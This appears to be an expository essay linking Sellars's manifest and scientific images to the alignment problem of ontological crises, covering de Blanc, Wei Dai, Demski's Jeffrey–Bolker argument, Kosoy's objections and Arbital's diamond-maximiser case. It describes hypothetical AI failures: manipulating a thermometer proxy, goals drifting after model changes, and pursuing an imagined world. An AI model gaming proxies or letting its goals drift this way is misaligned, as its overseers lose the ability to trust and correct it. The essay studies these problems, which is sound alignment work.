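# Whether an AI's values should rest on the manifest image or on the scientific image

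## The two images, and how a change of world model can unsettle a goal

AI alignment is the field that studies how to give artificial intelligence systems goals that people would endorse, and how to make those goals last. Most of these goals concern persons: that they live well, that nobody deceives or coerces them, that their own intentions count. Physics does not describe the world in these terms. An AI that came to model the world mainly through physics, or through a theory no human has yet thought of, would use a description in which the things its goals mention are not basic and may not appear at all. Should its goals stay tied to the everyday description, or be restated in terms of the new one? This question connects an old philosophical problem, how the world of common sense fits with the world of science, to a technical problem about machines whose model of the world changes while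 they pursue a goal.

### Two pictures of one world

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) named the two images in his 1962 essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*. He argued that philosophers now face two pictures of human beings in the world, the manifest image and the scientific image, which are about equally complex and each offered as complete. He used "image" to mean a conception, without implying that either one is unreal.

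The manifest image is the framework in which people first came to think of themselves as people. Sellars says outright that he does not mean naive belief by it. He imagines an earlier, "original" image in which every object was a person of some sort. If the wind blew down a house, it had either decided to do so or acted thoughtlessly, and someone might have persuaded it not to. Over time people pruned this picture. They came to see the wind as acting only from habit and impulse, and later as not acting at all in the full sense. The primary objects of the resulting manifest image are still persons, who deliberate, form habits, adopt policies and act in or out of character. It also includes animals, lower forms of life and "merely material" things such as rivers and stones. Persons are its basic objects in the sense that, within it, they are not groupings or properties of anything more basic.

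The manifest image also has room for statistics and careful observation. Someone who suspects that bad sleepers quarrel more, and checks this against a thousand households, is still working inside it. Sellars even includes a good part of psychology, namely any that keeps the ordinary notions of thought and feeling and tests claims about them against behaviour. He excludes, by stipulation, only reasoning that explains what people can perceive by postulating things they cannot. The manifest image therefore includes the fact that litmus paper turns red in acid, but the explanation, which relates a substance's chemical composition to the light it absorbs and emits, belongs to the scientific image.

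The scientific image is the picture built from such postulated entities. It is also an idealisation, since each science has its own picture. A physicist describes a human being as a swirl of particles, forces and fields, while a biochemist and a physiologist would each describe something else. Sellars expected these partial pictures to merge into one, in which a human being is a complex physical system, but he admitted that the work was far from done.

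The two images compete because each is meant to be the whole truth about its subject, so they can't simply be added together. For Sellars, the scientific image, once finished, would be the standard by which the manifest image is a useful but inadequate likeness. He grants that scientific theories rest on the everyday world, since scientists start from what they can see and measure. But he regards this dependence as one of method only, so it doesn't prevent the theories from discrediting that world.

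Sellars considers three ways to relate everyday objects to the particles that science describes. Everyday objects might simply be systems of particles, as a forest is a number of trees. They might be what really exists, with talk of particles being a tool for dealing with them. Or they might be the way systems of particles appear to human minds. The first answer works for many properties. No rung is a ladder, but it is easy to see how pieces of wood with the right shapes, joined in the right way, make one. The answer seems to fail for a pink ice cube, which looks pink in every region, however small, because no arrangement of colourless particles seems to add up to that. Sellars therefore rejects the first answer and accepts the third. His rejection relies on the principle that every property of a system consists of properties of its parts and relations between them, and he says that he does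 not defend this principle in the essay. The example doesn't settle whether a person's welfare is more like being a ladder or being pink.

Readers differ over how much of the manifest image Sellars meant to keep. In *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image* (1999), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen reads Sellars as saying that the scientific image must eventually displace the manifest one altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he gave science final authority only in describing and explaining, and kept the language of norms and intentions alongside it. Sellars's essay supports the encyclopedia's reading, since he compares his aim to stereoscopic vision, in which two views fuse, and adds that the manifest image is not overwhelmed in the result.

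Van Fraassen's deeper complaint is that the whole contrast between the images may be an illusion. Defenders of the scientific image contrast its precision with the vagueness of common sense, but he argues that both images are vague. His example is the shape of a beer glass. Seventeenth-century physicists took it to be a geometrical object. Later mathematicians found several different ways to make that notion exact, and van Fraassen sees nothing in the older physics, and no experiment, that picks out one of them. He would rather drop talk of world pictures entirely. This is a fair warning against treating the scientific image as a finished inventory in which an AI could look things up. But the difficulty about AI goals requires only a goal stated in one set of terms and a model that uses another, not two complete pictures of the world.

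### A temperature goal in a quantum model

Peter de Blanc (2011) gave this mismatch its usual name, an ontological crisis, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve a goal. Its ontology is the set of things and properties in its model of the world, which also determines the states that the model allows the world to be in. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's ontology, the utility function is a mapping U: O₀ → ℝ, from those states to the real numbers.

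De Blanc's example is an agent schooled in classical physics whose task is to hold a region of space at a particular temperature. Its model contains atoms, and it computes temperature from their motion. For a simple gas of N atoms the computation is short:

T = (2 / 3Nk) × Σ ½mv²

Here m and v are the mass and speed of each atom, the sum runs over all the atoms in the region, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the target temperature is T*, a suitable utility function is U = −|T − T*|, which assigns a number to every state of the model and is highest when T equals T*.

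When a quantum model replaces the agent's original one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, as de Blanc observes, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The sum over atoms then has no terms. Although the agent now predicts the region's behaviour better, it can no longer rank one outcome above another.

An ontological shift is a change of this kind, in which a new model replaces some of the things and properties of the old one. In ordinary learning, the agent keeps the same model, so one that discovers a draught in the room revises its estimate of where the atoms are going but still models the same atoms. Sellars drew a similar distinction in his story about the original image. He held that when people stopped thinking of trees as persons, they changed a category and did not merely drop a belief. An agent is in an ontological crisis when an ontological shift leaves its goal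 no longer well defined.

Physicists kept the notion of temperature through the quantum revolution, but they had to decide which definition to keep, and the agent would too. One candidate is the old one, the average energy of motion. Another, standard in thermodynamics, defines temperature by how a system's entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements open to it) changes as its energy changes. The two agree for an ordinary gas at room temperature, but they differ near absolute zero, because confined quantum particles keep some energy of motion even at zero temperature. An agent told to keep a region extremely cold would behave differently depending on the definition, and its original formula doesn't determine which one to use.

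An agent whose designers had not foreseen a change of world model might simply stop. Wei Dai's 2012 essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a household robot that collects spare change and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, so the utility function receives inputs of the wrong type and the program crashes.

A change of world model can also cause a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes an agent with unlimited computing power and the goal of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers, who know no nuclear or quantum physics, have built it to consider only universes of classical atoms. When it sees quantum evidence, it cannot adopt the right theory. The simplest hypothesis left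 to it is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer, and we can't predict what it would do to the actual universe meanwhile. A temperature agent with the same design would likewise try to warm or cool a place that does not exist.

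De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the model. The temperature agent would then aim at a certain thermometer reading. But its builders wanted a warm room, and the agent can get that reading by holding a match to the thermometer. De Blanc rejects the approach because any such signal is a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about, and an agent may learn to manipulate it.

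A new way of representing the world can also unsettle a goal, and is more likely to do so than new physics. A realistic AI would not track every atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. According to LessWrong, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent the things it cares about long before it found a new fundamental theory. A goal defined in terms of the old representation would then no longer match the AI's model of the world, just as it might not after a change in physics.

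### From temperature to a person's welfare

If the goal is "keep this person well" instead of the temperature goal, the agent begins with a model that contains persons, each with facts attached about mood, pain, health and desires. Wei Dai compares the everyday notion of pain to a label fixed to a "person entity", and suggests that human preferences take their inputs in that form. The utility function maps the labels on one particular person to a number. If the agent then switches to a model of particles with positions and velocities, the new model contains neither the labels nor the person entity they were attached to.

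The step has the same form as before, but the repair is much harder. Temperature had an exact formula to begin with, and there were only a few candidates to replace it. Nobody has a formula for calculating how well someone's life is going from the positions of particles, and nobody had an exact one in everyday terms either. Even the word "this" is hard to define in terms of particles, since the agent needs some rule for which ones belong to the person, now and next year.

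Any rule the agent adopts will settle moral questions as a side effect. Suppose it redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. According to the LessWrong article, chimpanzees can reason from means to ends and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than humans and no recursive language. Any boundary the agent chooses for the new definition will determine how much chimpanzees matter, which the old all-or-nothing category left unclear.

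Sellars's distinction is useful here because it shows another difference between the two agents. The temperature agent moves from one part of the scientific image to another, because classical atoms are already postulated entities, while the agent looking after a person moves from the manifest image to the scientific one. Writers on alignment seldom use Sellars's vocabulary, and neither de Blanc nor Wei Dai does, but the move that worries them is very often the one from the manifest image to the scientific image.

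LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, a short reference entry, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example, since motives that rested on a religious view of life may suddenly make no sense. Wei Dai is unconvinced, because the self, other people and inanimate matter all remain in such a person's world after the gods are gone, so the new ontology is hardly different from the old. That seems right if we judge the change by how many of the goal's terms lose their meaning, and not by how much it hurts. By this measure, hardly anyone has completely changed ontologies. Wei Dai describes people as keeping their everyday ontology and consulting physics when it helps with a prediction.

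### Four answers and three questions

There are four main proposals for what should happen to an AI's goal when its world model changes. Anchoring keeps the goal defined over person-level concepts, such as person, intention, consent, manipulation and welfare. The AI may use any physics to predict an outcome, but it must judge the outcome by how the person is doing. Translation restates the goal in the new ontology using a mapping between the old and the new, and de Blanc's paper contains an early method for building one. Revision lets the goal itself change with the ontology, on the view that a better account of what exists may show that some of the old concerns rested on a mistake. Extension by reflection applies the old concepts to new cases one at a time, as thoughtful people do when they meet a case that their words don't clearly cover.

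Arguments for these proposals often conflate three questions: what will happen to an AI's goals when its ontology shifts, what designers can make happen, and what should happen.

William Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that an AI able to do pioneering science will have to be open to drift in its values, because the same radical inquiry that yields discoveries also unsettles goals. If this forecast is correct, anchoring is hard to achieve in very capable systems, but the drift need not be an improvement. An AI whose concern for people had dissolved along with its concept of a person would also fit the forecast.

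De Blanc asks the engineering question of whether a systematic procedure can turn a utility function defined on an old ontology into a sensible one on a new ontology. LessWrong's article on diamonds treats this as an open problem and says that there is not yet even a candidate formula for the common-sense answer. Even if a procedure worked, it would still be unclear whether designers should use it on a goal as important as human welfare.

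*Rescuing the utility function*, from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment, addresses the third question. It argues that discovering what a valued thing consists of should not, by default, change how much one values it, and it openly labels this a normative principle, not a descriptive theory. Its example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might keep caring about heat under its new description, while others might conclude that warmth never existed and stop caring. The article concedes that both attitudes are consistent, so coherence cannot decide between them, and the case for keeping the value has to appeal to people who are still undecided.

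The three questions affect one another. Telling designers that they ought to anchor an AI's goals would be pointless if no design could do it, and a reliable forecast of drift would be a reason to look for a remedy early. But an answer about value does not follow directly from an answer about prediction. Human beings learned quantum mechanics and went on caring about their children, which is some evidence about human psychology. Taken alone, it is poor evidence about machines that represent the world differently, and it does not show that people were right to go on caring.

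## The case for leaving goals in terms of persons, intentions and welfare

Suppose an AI looks after a woman called Ana, and its goal is for her to be well. If the goal stays anchored in terms of persons and welfare, a better model of the world improves the AI's predictions, such as what a new drug would do to her, but doesn't change what counts as success.

The arguments for this arrangement come from very different sources. Sellars thought that no scientific description could do what the concept of a person does. Wei Dai observed that humans already live with roughly this arrangement. One framework in decision theory allows rational preferences to attach to events at any level of description, without requiring a lowest level. Opponents of anchoring can also draw on each of these arguments.

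### What calling someone a person adds

At the end of his essay, Sellars says that even if scientists could account for sensations and feelings, the task of explaining how persons fit into a world of physical systems would remain. Persons face standards, including ethical and logical ones, that often conflict with what they want and that they may or may not live up to.

Sellars holds that the concept of a person can't be built out of scientific concepts in the way that the concepts of biochemistry could in principle be built out of subatomic physics. He calls the task "in principle impossible" as a matter of logic, but he only outlines an argument, saying that he will give the essential clues and won't argue the point explicitly. He does think that a defender of the task could answer the familiar objection that persons make real choices and could have acted otherwise, whereas physical systems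 evolve by law. "She could have done otherwise" would be reconstructed as an enormously complicated defined concept, quite different from the claim that a physical system might have ended up in another state from the same starting conditions.

Sellars takes his main clue from the example of a person who wanted to do one thing, thought it a duty to do another, and was forced to do a third. He grants that saying this describes the person, though not as one might describe a scientific specimen. The speaker also does something more, which no scientific reconstruction can capture.

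On the surface, the extra element is rights and duties, since to think of a creature as a person is to think of oneself as bound to it by both. Sellars thinks these rest on membership in a community, a group whose members each think of themselves as members. The community's basic principles are intentions its members share, of the form "We shall do actions of kind A in circumstances of kind C". Someone who thinks such a thought is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything.

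He adds in a footnote that a shared intention is more than a private intention that everybody happens to have. If every passenger on a platform privately means to let others off the train before boarding, one who pushes on first has merely changed her mind. But if "we let people off first" is a rule among them, she has broken it, and the others can complain. Still, nobody really shares a community's intention unless it is reflected, where relevant, in what that person privately intends.

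If this is right, better science can't make the concept of a person obsolete, though it might replace a definition of temperature. The definition describes something, so a more accurate description can replace it, but "We shall not coerce Ana" expresses an intention, which no description can replace. An AI with a perfect physical account of every event that people call coercion could predict exactly when they would protest and still not intend to refrain from coercing them.

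This protects an AI's goal less than it first appears, because of the kind of impossibility Sellars has in mind. Giladi (2022), in *Persons, Peirceish, Perfidious Pluralism*, explains it by contrasting Sellars with the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson allowed that for each mental word there might be some physical expression, perhaps hopelessly long, that applies to exactly the same cases. Sellars's claim, as Giladi reads him, is that the physical expression would not mean what the everyday word means, whatever it applied to.

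But a utility function only has to assign numbers to outcomes, and it assigns the same numbers whether its rule uses the word "coercion" or a physical expression that picks out the same events. If such an expression exists, an AI could use it and prefer exactly the same outcomes as it would under the original goal. Sellars's argument gives no reason to think that no such expression exists.

The same reply works against a more specific objection of Giladi's. A standard way to remove everyday psychological words from a theory goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A theorist writes down the claims of everyday psychology about pains and intentions, replaces the psychological words with variables, and asserts that some states, presumably in the brain, stand in all the relations listed. Giladi objects that the resulting sentence has no normative content, and that whoever makes the swap relies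 on norms such as simplicity and plausibility to decide that it is worth making. Both points seem correct, but neither shows that the swap would change how outcomes are ranked.

Sellars also demands more than anchoring usually provides. On his account, labelling Ana a "person" in the AI's world model only adds another description of her, though a designer might think it safely anchors the goal. To treat Ana as a person, the AI would have to think of itself and her as belonging to one community, and its own intentions would have to reflect that community's intentions. Sellars's examples of possible members include dolphins and Martians, and he holds that the widest community a person belongs to consists of everyone with whom that person can have meaningful discourse. A machine that can hold a conversation is therefore at least a candidate, but a utility function defined over labels would not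 be enough to make it a member.

### What Sellars gives to the other side

Sellars says that the framework of persons has to be joined to the scientific image, and that people would do this by replacing their everyday descriptions of what they intend to do, and of the circumstances in which they intend to do it, with scientific ones. In the formula "We shall do A in circumstances C", "we shall" would stay, while A and C would be restated in scientific terms. For example, "We shall not cause Ana pain" might become "We shall not bring about activity of this type in that nervous system".

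Applied to an AI, this position gives advocates of translation most of what they want. A utility function ranks outcomes, and outcomes belong with A and C in the formula. Sellars would therefore leave the commitment itself in terms of persons and intentions but translate its content into scientific terms. He admits that, when he wrote, people could do this only in imagination.

Giladi thinks the joining is one-sided. On his reading, the normative vocabulary of the manifest image completes the scientific image, while the manifest image itself will in an important sense "wither away". He distinguishes this sharply from reconciling the two images as equals, though he concedes that Sellars also uses the word "reconciled" for the task. If Giladi is right, anyone who cites Sellars in favour of anchoring has to explain why an AI should keep the everyday description of Ana's situation when Sellars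 expected human beings to move on from it.

Ana's plans would be easier to restate in scientific terms than her pain. Sellars compares thoughts to the moves in a chess game that someone follows by telegraph. The follower can track the moves without knowing what the pieces look like, since a bishop is whatever plays the part of a bishop. If people also conceive of thoughts by the part they play, a thought could turn out to be a process in the brain. Sensations are harder, for the same reason that the pink ice cube was. Every part of a coloured patch in experience is itself coloured, whereas the activity of a group of neurons eventually divides into the states of single neurons, which are not themselves groups. Sellars can only speculate that a future physics without particles at its foundation might make room for sensations. The difficulty with pain matters because relief from pain is about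 the least controversial part of anyone's welfare.

John McDowell thinks that Sellars conceded too much. *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World* (Valencia 2025), a thesis on their dispute, traces McDowell's complaint to a single assumption that McDowell calls scientism, the view that nature contains only what the natural sciences describe. Anyone who assumes this will think that norms need a special explanation before they can count as real. McDowell replies that people acquire a "second nature" when they grow up into a language and its customs. They learn to respond to reasons, and this ability is as much a part of nature as digestion, even though norms rather than causal laws govern it. On his view, the everyday description of Ana's situation is adequate without a scientific restatement.

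The charge of scientism is disputed. A reviewer of *The Engaged Intellect* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found it puzzling, because McDowell sets a low bar for realism about morality yet scorns Sellars's realism about science. Valencia, who sympathises with McDowell, calls the outcome a stalemate. Even if McDowell is right, he defends the everyday concepts as they occur in people with a human upbringing and does not explain how a machine without one would acquire them, so an AI's designers would still have to work that out. Neither McDowell's argument nor Sellars's guarantees that these particular concepts are clear enough to build a goal on, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that they are confused.

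### How people manage without a translation

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* suggests how human beings kept their everyday values after learning physics. The everyday model represents oneself, other people and inanimate matter separately, which makes some values very easy to hold. To be selfish, a person only has to treat the item labelled "self" differently from the others. An AI whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed physical description of itself.

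People who learn physics keep this model and add rules of thumb for using a formula where one helps. A doctor treating Ana for back pain, for example, starts with a person who hurts, uses pharmacology to work out that a certain dose will block certain receptors for six hours, and then predicts that Ana will hurt less until the evening. This requires two small links, one from the complaint to the receptors and one from the receptors to the relief. Researchers can establish both by experiment without settling what pain is.

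Wei Dai calls the arrangement "rather clever" because it lets people use new physics without deciding which movements of particles count as pain, or as themselves. A commenter on the essay went further and saw no crisis, arguing that the discovery that apples consist of atoms did not make them harder to eat.

Anchored values are about the world, by way of a person's everyday model, and not only about a picture in someone's head. Another comment on the essay explains why. If m is the process by which the world, in state w, gives rise to the person's model, and V is the value the person places on that model, then V(m(w)) is a value for the state of the world itself.

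The weak point is m. If Ana fakes a smile, the process that actually runs in an observer produces a model in which she is happy, and the combined function gives her situation the highest score. This is the same problem as with the match and the thermometer. Designers would have to define the goal by the model the process would produce when it works properly, and specify what "properly" means.

Humans are good evidence that anchoring is feasible. Unlike the change-collecting robot, which crashed, people can add a new theory and keep using their old model. An AI could have the same layout, with detailed scientific models feeding a person-level layer and the goal taking its inputs only from that layer. It would need enough local bridges between the two to make its predictions useful, but not a complete translation of "Ana is well" into physics.

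People may, however, keep the everyday model because they have no alternative. Nobody can predict what a friend will do by simulating her neurons, so people rely on the concept of a person many times a day. An AI that could run the simulation might not need that concept to make predictions, and training that rewards accuracy and economy might remove it. No human has ever been able to run such a simulation, so human psychology is a poor guide to what would happen.

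Values may also be more stable within one life than across generations. In another comment, a reader proposed that a person's preferences and ontology develop together in childhood and then largely set, but warned that this was armchair evolutionary psychology. On this view, adults add new heuristics to old values, while their children grow up with a different picture of the world and acquire preferences to match. Another reader doubted this, because adults who move away or change jobs readily form new loyalties. But if the proposal is even roughly right, an AI that its developers repeatedly retrain may resemble a line of generations more than one adult, and values do shift between generations.

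Wei Dai doubts that the human method will keep working even for humans in a future where many people have unfamiliar kinds of mind, exist in vast numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Suppose that someone makes two running copies of Ana's mind, and one of them is in pain. The everyday model treats Ana as one person and has no rule for deciding which copy counts as her. Milder versions of the problem already exist. A sceptic in the discussion who wanted a present-day example was asked in reply when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, and whether animals can.

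So Wei Dai treats the method as a way to postpone the crisis. To confront it fully, people would have to adopt a model based on actual physics and translate their values to fit. There may be no principled way to do that, because evolution assembled the everyday model haphazardly. Someone who favours anchoring can accept this and still recommend the human method while the strange cases remain rare, but it is harder to recommend for an AI that might create them.

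### Preferences without a lowest level

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues that rational preferences don't need an underlying physical description. This challenges the view so far, in which everyday terms seemed to be a convenience and an agent's preferences really ought to be stated in physical terms.

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets. An agent's beliefs are about which world is actual, where a world is one complete physical configuration of the universe, made of some basic stuff such as quarks or strings. Its preferences are a utility function that assigns a real number to each world. This function is computable, meaning that a program given the description of a world can calculate its utility to any desired accuracy and halt. Demski worried that he might be attacking a straw man, but Ben Pace, who reviewed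 the post, said he had held the view.

Reductive utility demands a lot of the utility function, which receives only physical facts and must derive everything else from them. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about consciousness, the function has to contain what Demski calls a consciousness-detector. The AI that looks after Ana would need detectors for Ana and for wellness, both written in the terms of current physics, and both may stop working when physical theory changes. The view also implies that an agent that knew the position of every particle could not still wonder whether Ana's life was going well, because the physical facts would leave no room for doubt about value.

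Demski's alternative goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts from events, which are things that may or may not be the case, such as that it rains, that Ana is well, or that an electron is in a certain state. The agent can negate events and join them with "and" and "or", but the theory does not treat them as sets of complete worlds. A complete world would be an event specific enough to settle everything, and the axioms imply that no such event exists, because every event can be divided further. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later post that compares this framework with Leonard Savage's older one, describes events as propositions that the agent can meaningfully entertain, including propositions about its own actions. In this framework, the agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so they have the same standing.

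Each event A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which measures roughly how welcome the news of A would be. If A and B cannot both happen, the numbers must satisfy an averaging rule:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In words, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two desirabilities, with each weighted by its probability. If A is twice as likely as B, it counts for twice as much. It follows that when an event E can come about in exactly two ways, E₁ and E₂, its desirability is

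V(E) = P(E₁ | E)V(E₁) + P(E₂ | E)V(E₂)

where P(E₁ | E) is the probability of E₁ given that E happens.

An agent can use this rule without knowing any physics. Suppose Ana has a fever, and the AI can either call a doctor or wait. Whichever it does, it assigns a value of 10 to her being well tomorrow and −20 to her not being well. It thinks she has a 0.9 chance of being well if it calls and a 0.6 chance if it waits. Calling is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so it calls. If the AI later studies biochemistry, it may revise the 0.9 and the 0.6, and may act differently as a result, but it doesn't need to change the 10 or the −20. The new science affects its choice only through the probabilities, as anchoring requires.

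This also explains why the framework seems to suit an agent whose model keeps changing. Reductive utility requires an exact definition of "Ana is well" in physical terms. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the AI can add physical events to its model and connect them to "Ana is well" by probabilities, which it can learn from evidence and correct later. Demski adds that he finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions".

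### What coherence leaves open

Does a coherent agent have to keep its goal anchored, then? Suppose that "Ana is well" has the value 10, and that the AI learns enough physics to divide this event into two cases. They differ in some microscopic respect, and given that Ana is well, their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The averaging rule requires only that

0.3 × V(first case) + 0.7 × V(second case) = 10

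The values 10 and 10 satisfy the equation, since 3 + 7 = 10. So do 24 and 4, since 7.2 + 2.8 = 10. One equation with two unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and some are alarming, such as −60 and 40. An AI with those values would regard the first way for Ana to be well as a disaster.

All of these agents currently agree about how good it is that Ana is well, but they disagree once the AI learns more. For example, new measurements might change the conditional probabilities to 0.5 each while the values of the two cases stay the same.

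| Values of the two cases | Value of "Ana is well" at 0.3 and 0.7 | Value of "Ana is well" at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 and 4 | 10 | 14 |
| −60 and 40 | 10 | −10 |

The discovery leaves the first agent's goal unchanged. The second agent now cares more about Ana being well than it did before, and the third now treats her being well as bad news. All three obeyed the averaging rule throughout. Coherence therefore permits anchoring but does not determine how an agent spreads value over the finer cases, and if the spread is uneven, the original value can drift as the physics improves.

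Designers can't simply require an even spread, because an uneven one is sometimes correct. In the second case, for example, Ana might have a slow infection that she can't yet feel. The original 10 would then be an average over futures that the AI could not tap apart, and 24 for the healthy case and 4 for the infected one may correctly represent what it should care about. Anchoring needs a more selective rule, that a physical difference should matter only so far as it affects, now or later, how Ana's life goes. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms neither imply nor forbid this rule, so designers would have to add it and decide which differences count as differences to her life.

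The AI might try to avoid the issue by having no preferences about the microscopic cases. Decision theorists do not generally regard such gaps as irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most of them follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without breaking any of the other rules. An AI with preferences only about Ana's welfare could meet this condition. But the requirement doesn't determine how the gaps are filled, and the AI may eventually face a choice that depends on a distinction it has never valued. It could then settle on −60 and 40 without being incoherent.

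Observers would have some chance of catching this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that preferences in this framework do not determine a single probability function, so someone who knew all of an AI's preferences could not always recover its exact beliefs and values. Indifference is easier to detect. An agent that gives both cases the value 10 will give up nothing to get one rather than the other, and every correct assignment of numbers to its preferences will make the two values equal. A tester who could offer the AI that choice could tell an even spread from an uneven one, but only for distinctions the tester had thought of and could describe.

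### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agents, reviewed Demski's post. She fully agrees that the ontology problem is real, and finds it more natural to specify preferences in terms of high-level concepts such as human welfare than in terms of quantum fields. But she questions how much the Jeffrey–Bolker framework helps.

Demski illustrates his point about computability with the procrastination paradox. An agent receives a utility of 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A program that reads through the agent's history can return 10 as soon as it finds a press, but if no press ever comes it will search forever, so the utility function is not computable. Ordinary commitments can be open-ended in the same way. For example, a promise to visit Ana one day is never broken on any particular date. Demski answers that an agent working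 with expectations needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, and doesn't have to read the whole history. It lowers that probability on each day that passes without a press.

Kosoy replies with a case in which that probability can't be computed. The agent presses the button on day n exactly when a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps. Anyone can compute what happens on a given day by running the program that far. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Replacing utilities with expectations therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in general. This objection matters less for anchoring than for Demski's wider argument. He later said that he had combined several separate points into one "false dichotomy for illustration", and the claim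 that desirability can attach directly to events like "Ana is well" doesn't depend on the claim about computability.

Kosoy also denies that the framework is necessary, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, offers a way to handle the ontology problem while keeping a utility function. Her alternative is compatible with the case for anchoring, which requires only that a rational agent may define its preferences in terms of persons.

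Her stronger objection is that the framework is insufficient. She argues that a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent constructs its propositions, explain how the agent updates their desirability after an observation, and prove that such an agent behaves as it should. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign sensible probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove, can supply much of this, but Kosoy does not think he has shown that it can. The missing language is the most serious gap for anchoring. The calculations above started with "Ana is well" as an event that already had a value. An AI that had rebuilt its model of the world would need a way to tell which of its new events, if any, was the same one.

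## The case for translating goals into the scientific ontology

Advocates of translation want a procedure for identifying what "Ana is well" corresponds to in a model that the AI has rebuilt. They argue that an agent plans by predicting the outcome of each available action and then ranking those outcomes. It uses its best model because any other would predict worse. If that model describes outcomes as arrangements of particles, the agent needs a goal that can rank arrangements of particles.

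Suppose that Ana's AI switches to a particle model with no persons in it, and that its designers leave the goal as it was. The old rule finds nothing to score in the new model, so let it give every outcome there the same value, 0. The AI is almost sure of the new model, but it keeps a one-in-a-million probability for some hypothesis in which persons are basic. The expected value of an action a is then

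0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × V(a)

where V(a) is the action's value if the person-based hypothesis is true. The first term is the same for every action, so the second decides everything, and the AI acts only for the sake of a world that it considers almost certainly unreal. That world also has to be a strange one, because something in it must be faking all the evidence for particles. What helps Ana there may do nothing for her here.

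Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that an agent which values all outcomes in some class of universes equally behaves exactly like one that is certain no such universe exists. For example, the diamond-making agent that ended up serving an imaginary universe outside a giant computer behaved as if it cared only about carbon atoms that have no parts.

Anchoring avoids this by keeping a person-level layer in the model that the AI plans with. But that layer needs connections to the rest of the model, and they may need rebuilding whenever the rest changes. Treating Ana's back pain required only two connections, and experiments could establish both. Translation is meant for an AI that needs far more connections, or whose training has removed the layer.

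### Finding diamond in an unfamiliar model

Arbital chose diamond as the goal because, unlike welfare, it seems easy to define, so a failure to translate it can't be blamed on a vague definition. But even with unlimited computing power, designers would face two difficulties in building an AI to maximise diamond.

The programmers who define diamond for an AI may not know what it ultimately consists of, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century. A definition of diamond written at the level physicists now consider fundamental fails if there is another level beneath it.

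The other difficulty, unknown representation, would remain even if physics were complete. Designers might know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. The standard illustration is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might describe how its actions lead to its sensory inputs, and relies most on those that have predicted the inputs best. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers can interpret a program's output because it has to match the stream of pixels. But they have no similar way to interpret the program's inner workings, which may contain a perfect atomic model of the world in a format that nobody recognises.

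In an extreme case described on Arbital, a program might predict the webcam's images well because it simulates a whole universe, in which an advanced civilisation has evolved and has some motive to guess the next pixel. To count the real diamonds, the designers would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, and work out what its members think about diamond.

As a remedy, Arbital explores restricting the agent to models written in a language its designers can read, with objects, causes and categories of similar things. The designers would not need to know in advance which symbol stands for carbon. They could write a program that searches for things with six parts of each of three kinds, bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, and run it again after every change of model. They could also show the agent pictures of diamonds and have it look for whatever causes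 them. Both methods depend on the hope that the best model in such a language will contain a natural category for diamond, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to specify when such a hope is justified. Ana's welfare would be much harder to search for, because no comparable structural description of it is known.

A successful search may still turn up cases that the designers never considered. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Designers who had never heard of neutrons could not have meant to include or exclude it, and no experiment will show what they should have meant. Arbital suggests that the agent first carry its goal over to ordinary carbon, then identify the doubtful cases and ask its programmers about them. But the agent's concept of a programmer is also defined within an ontology. If its goal describes programmers as made of carbon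 atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them.

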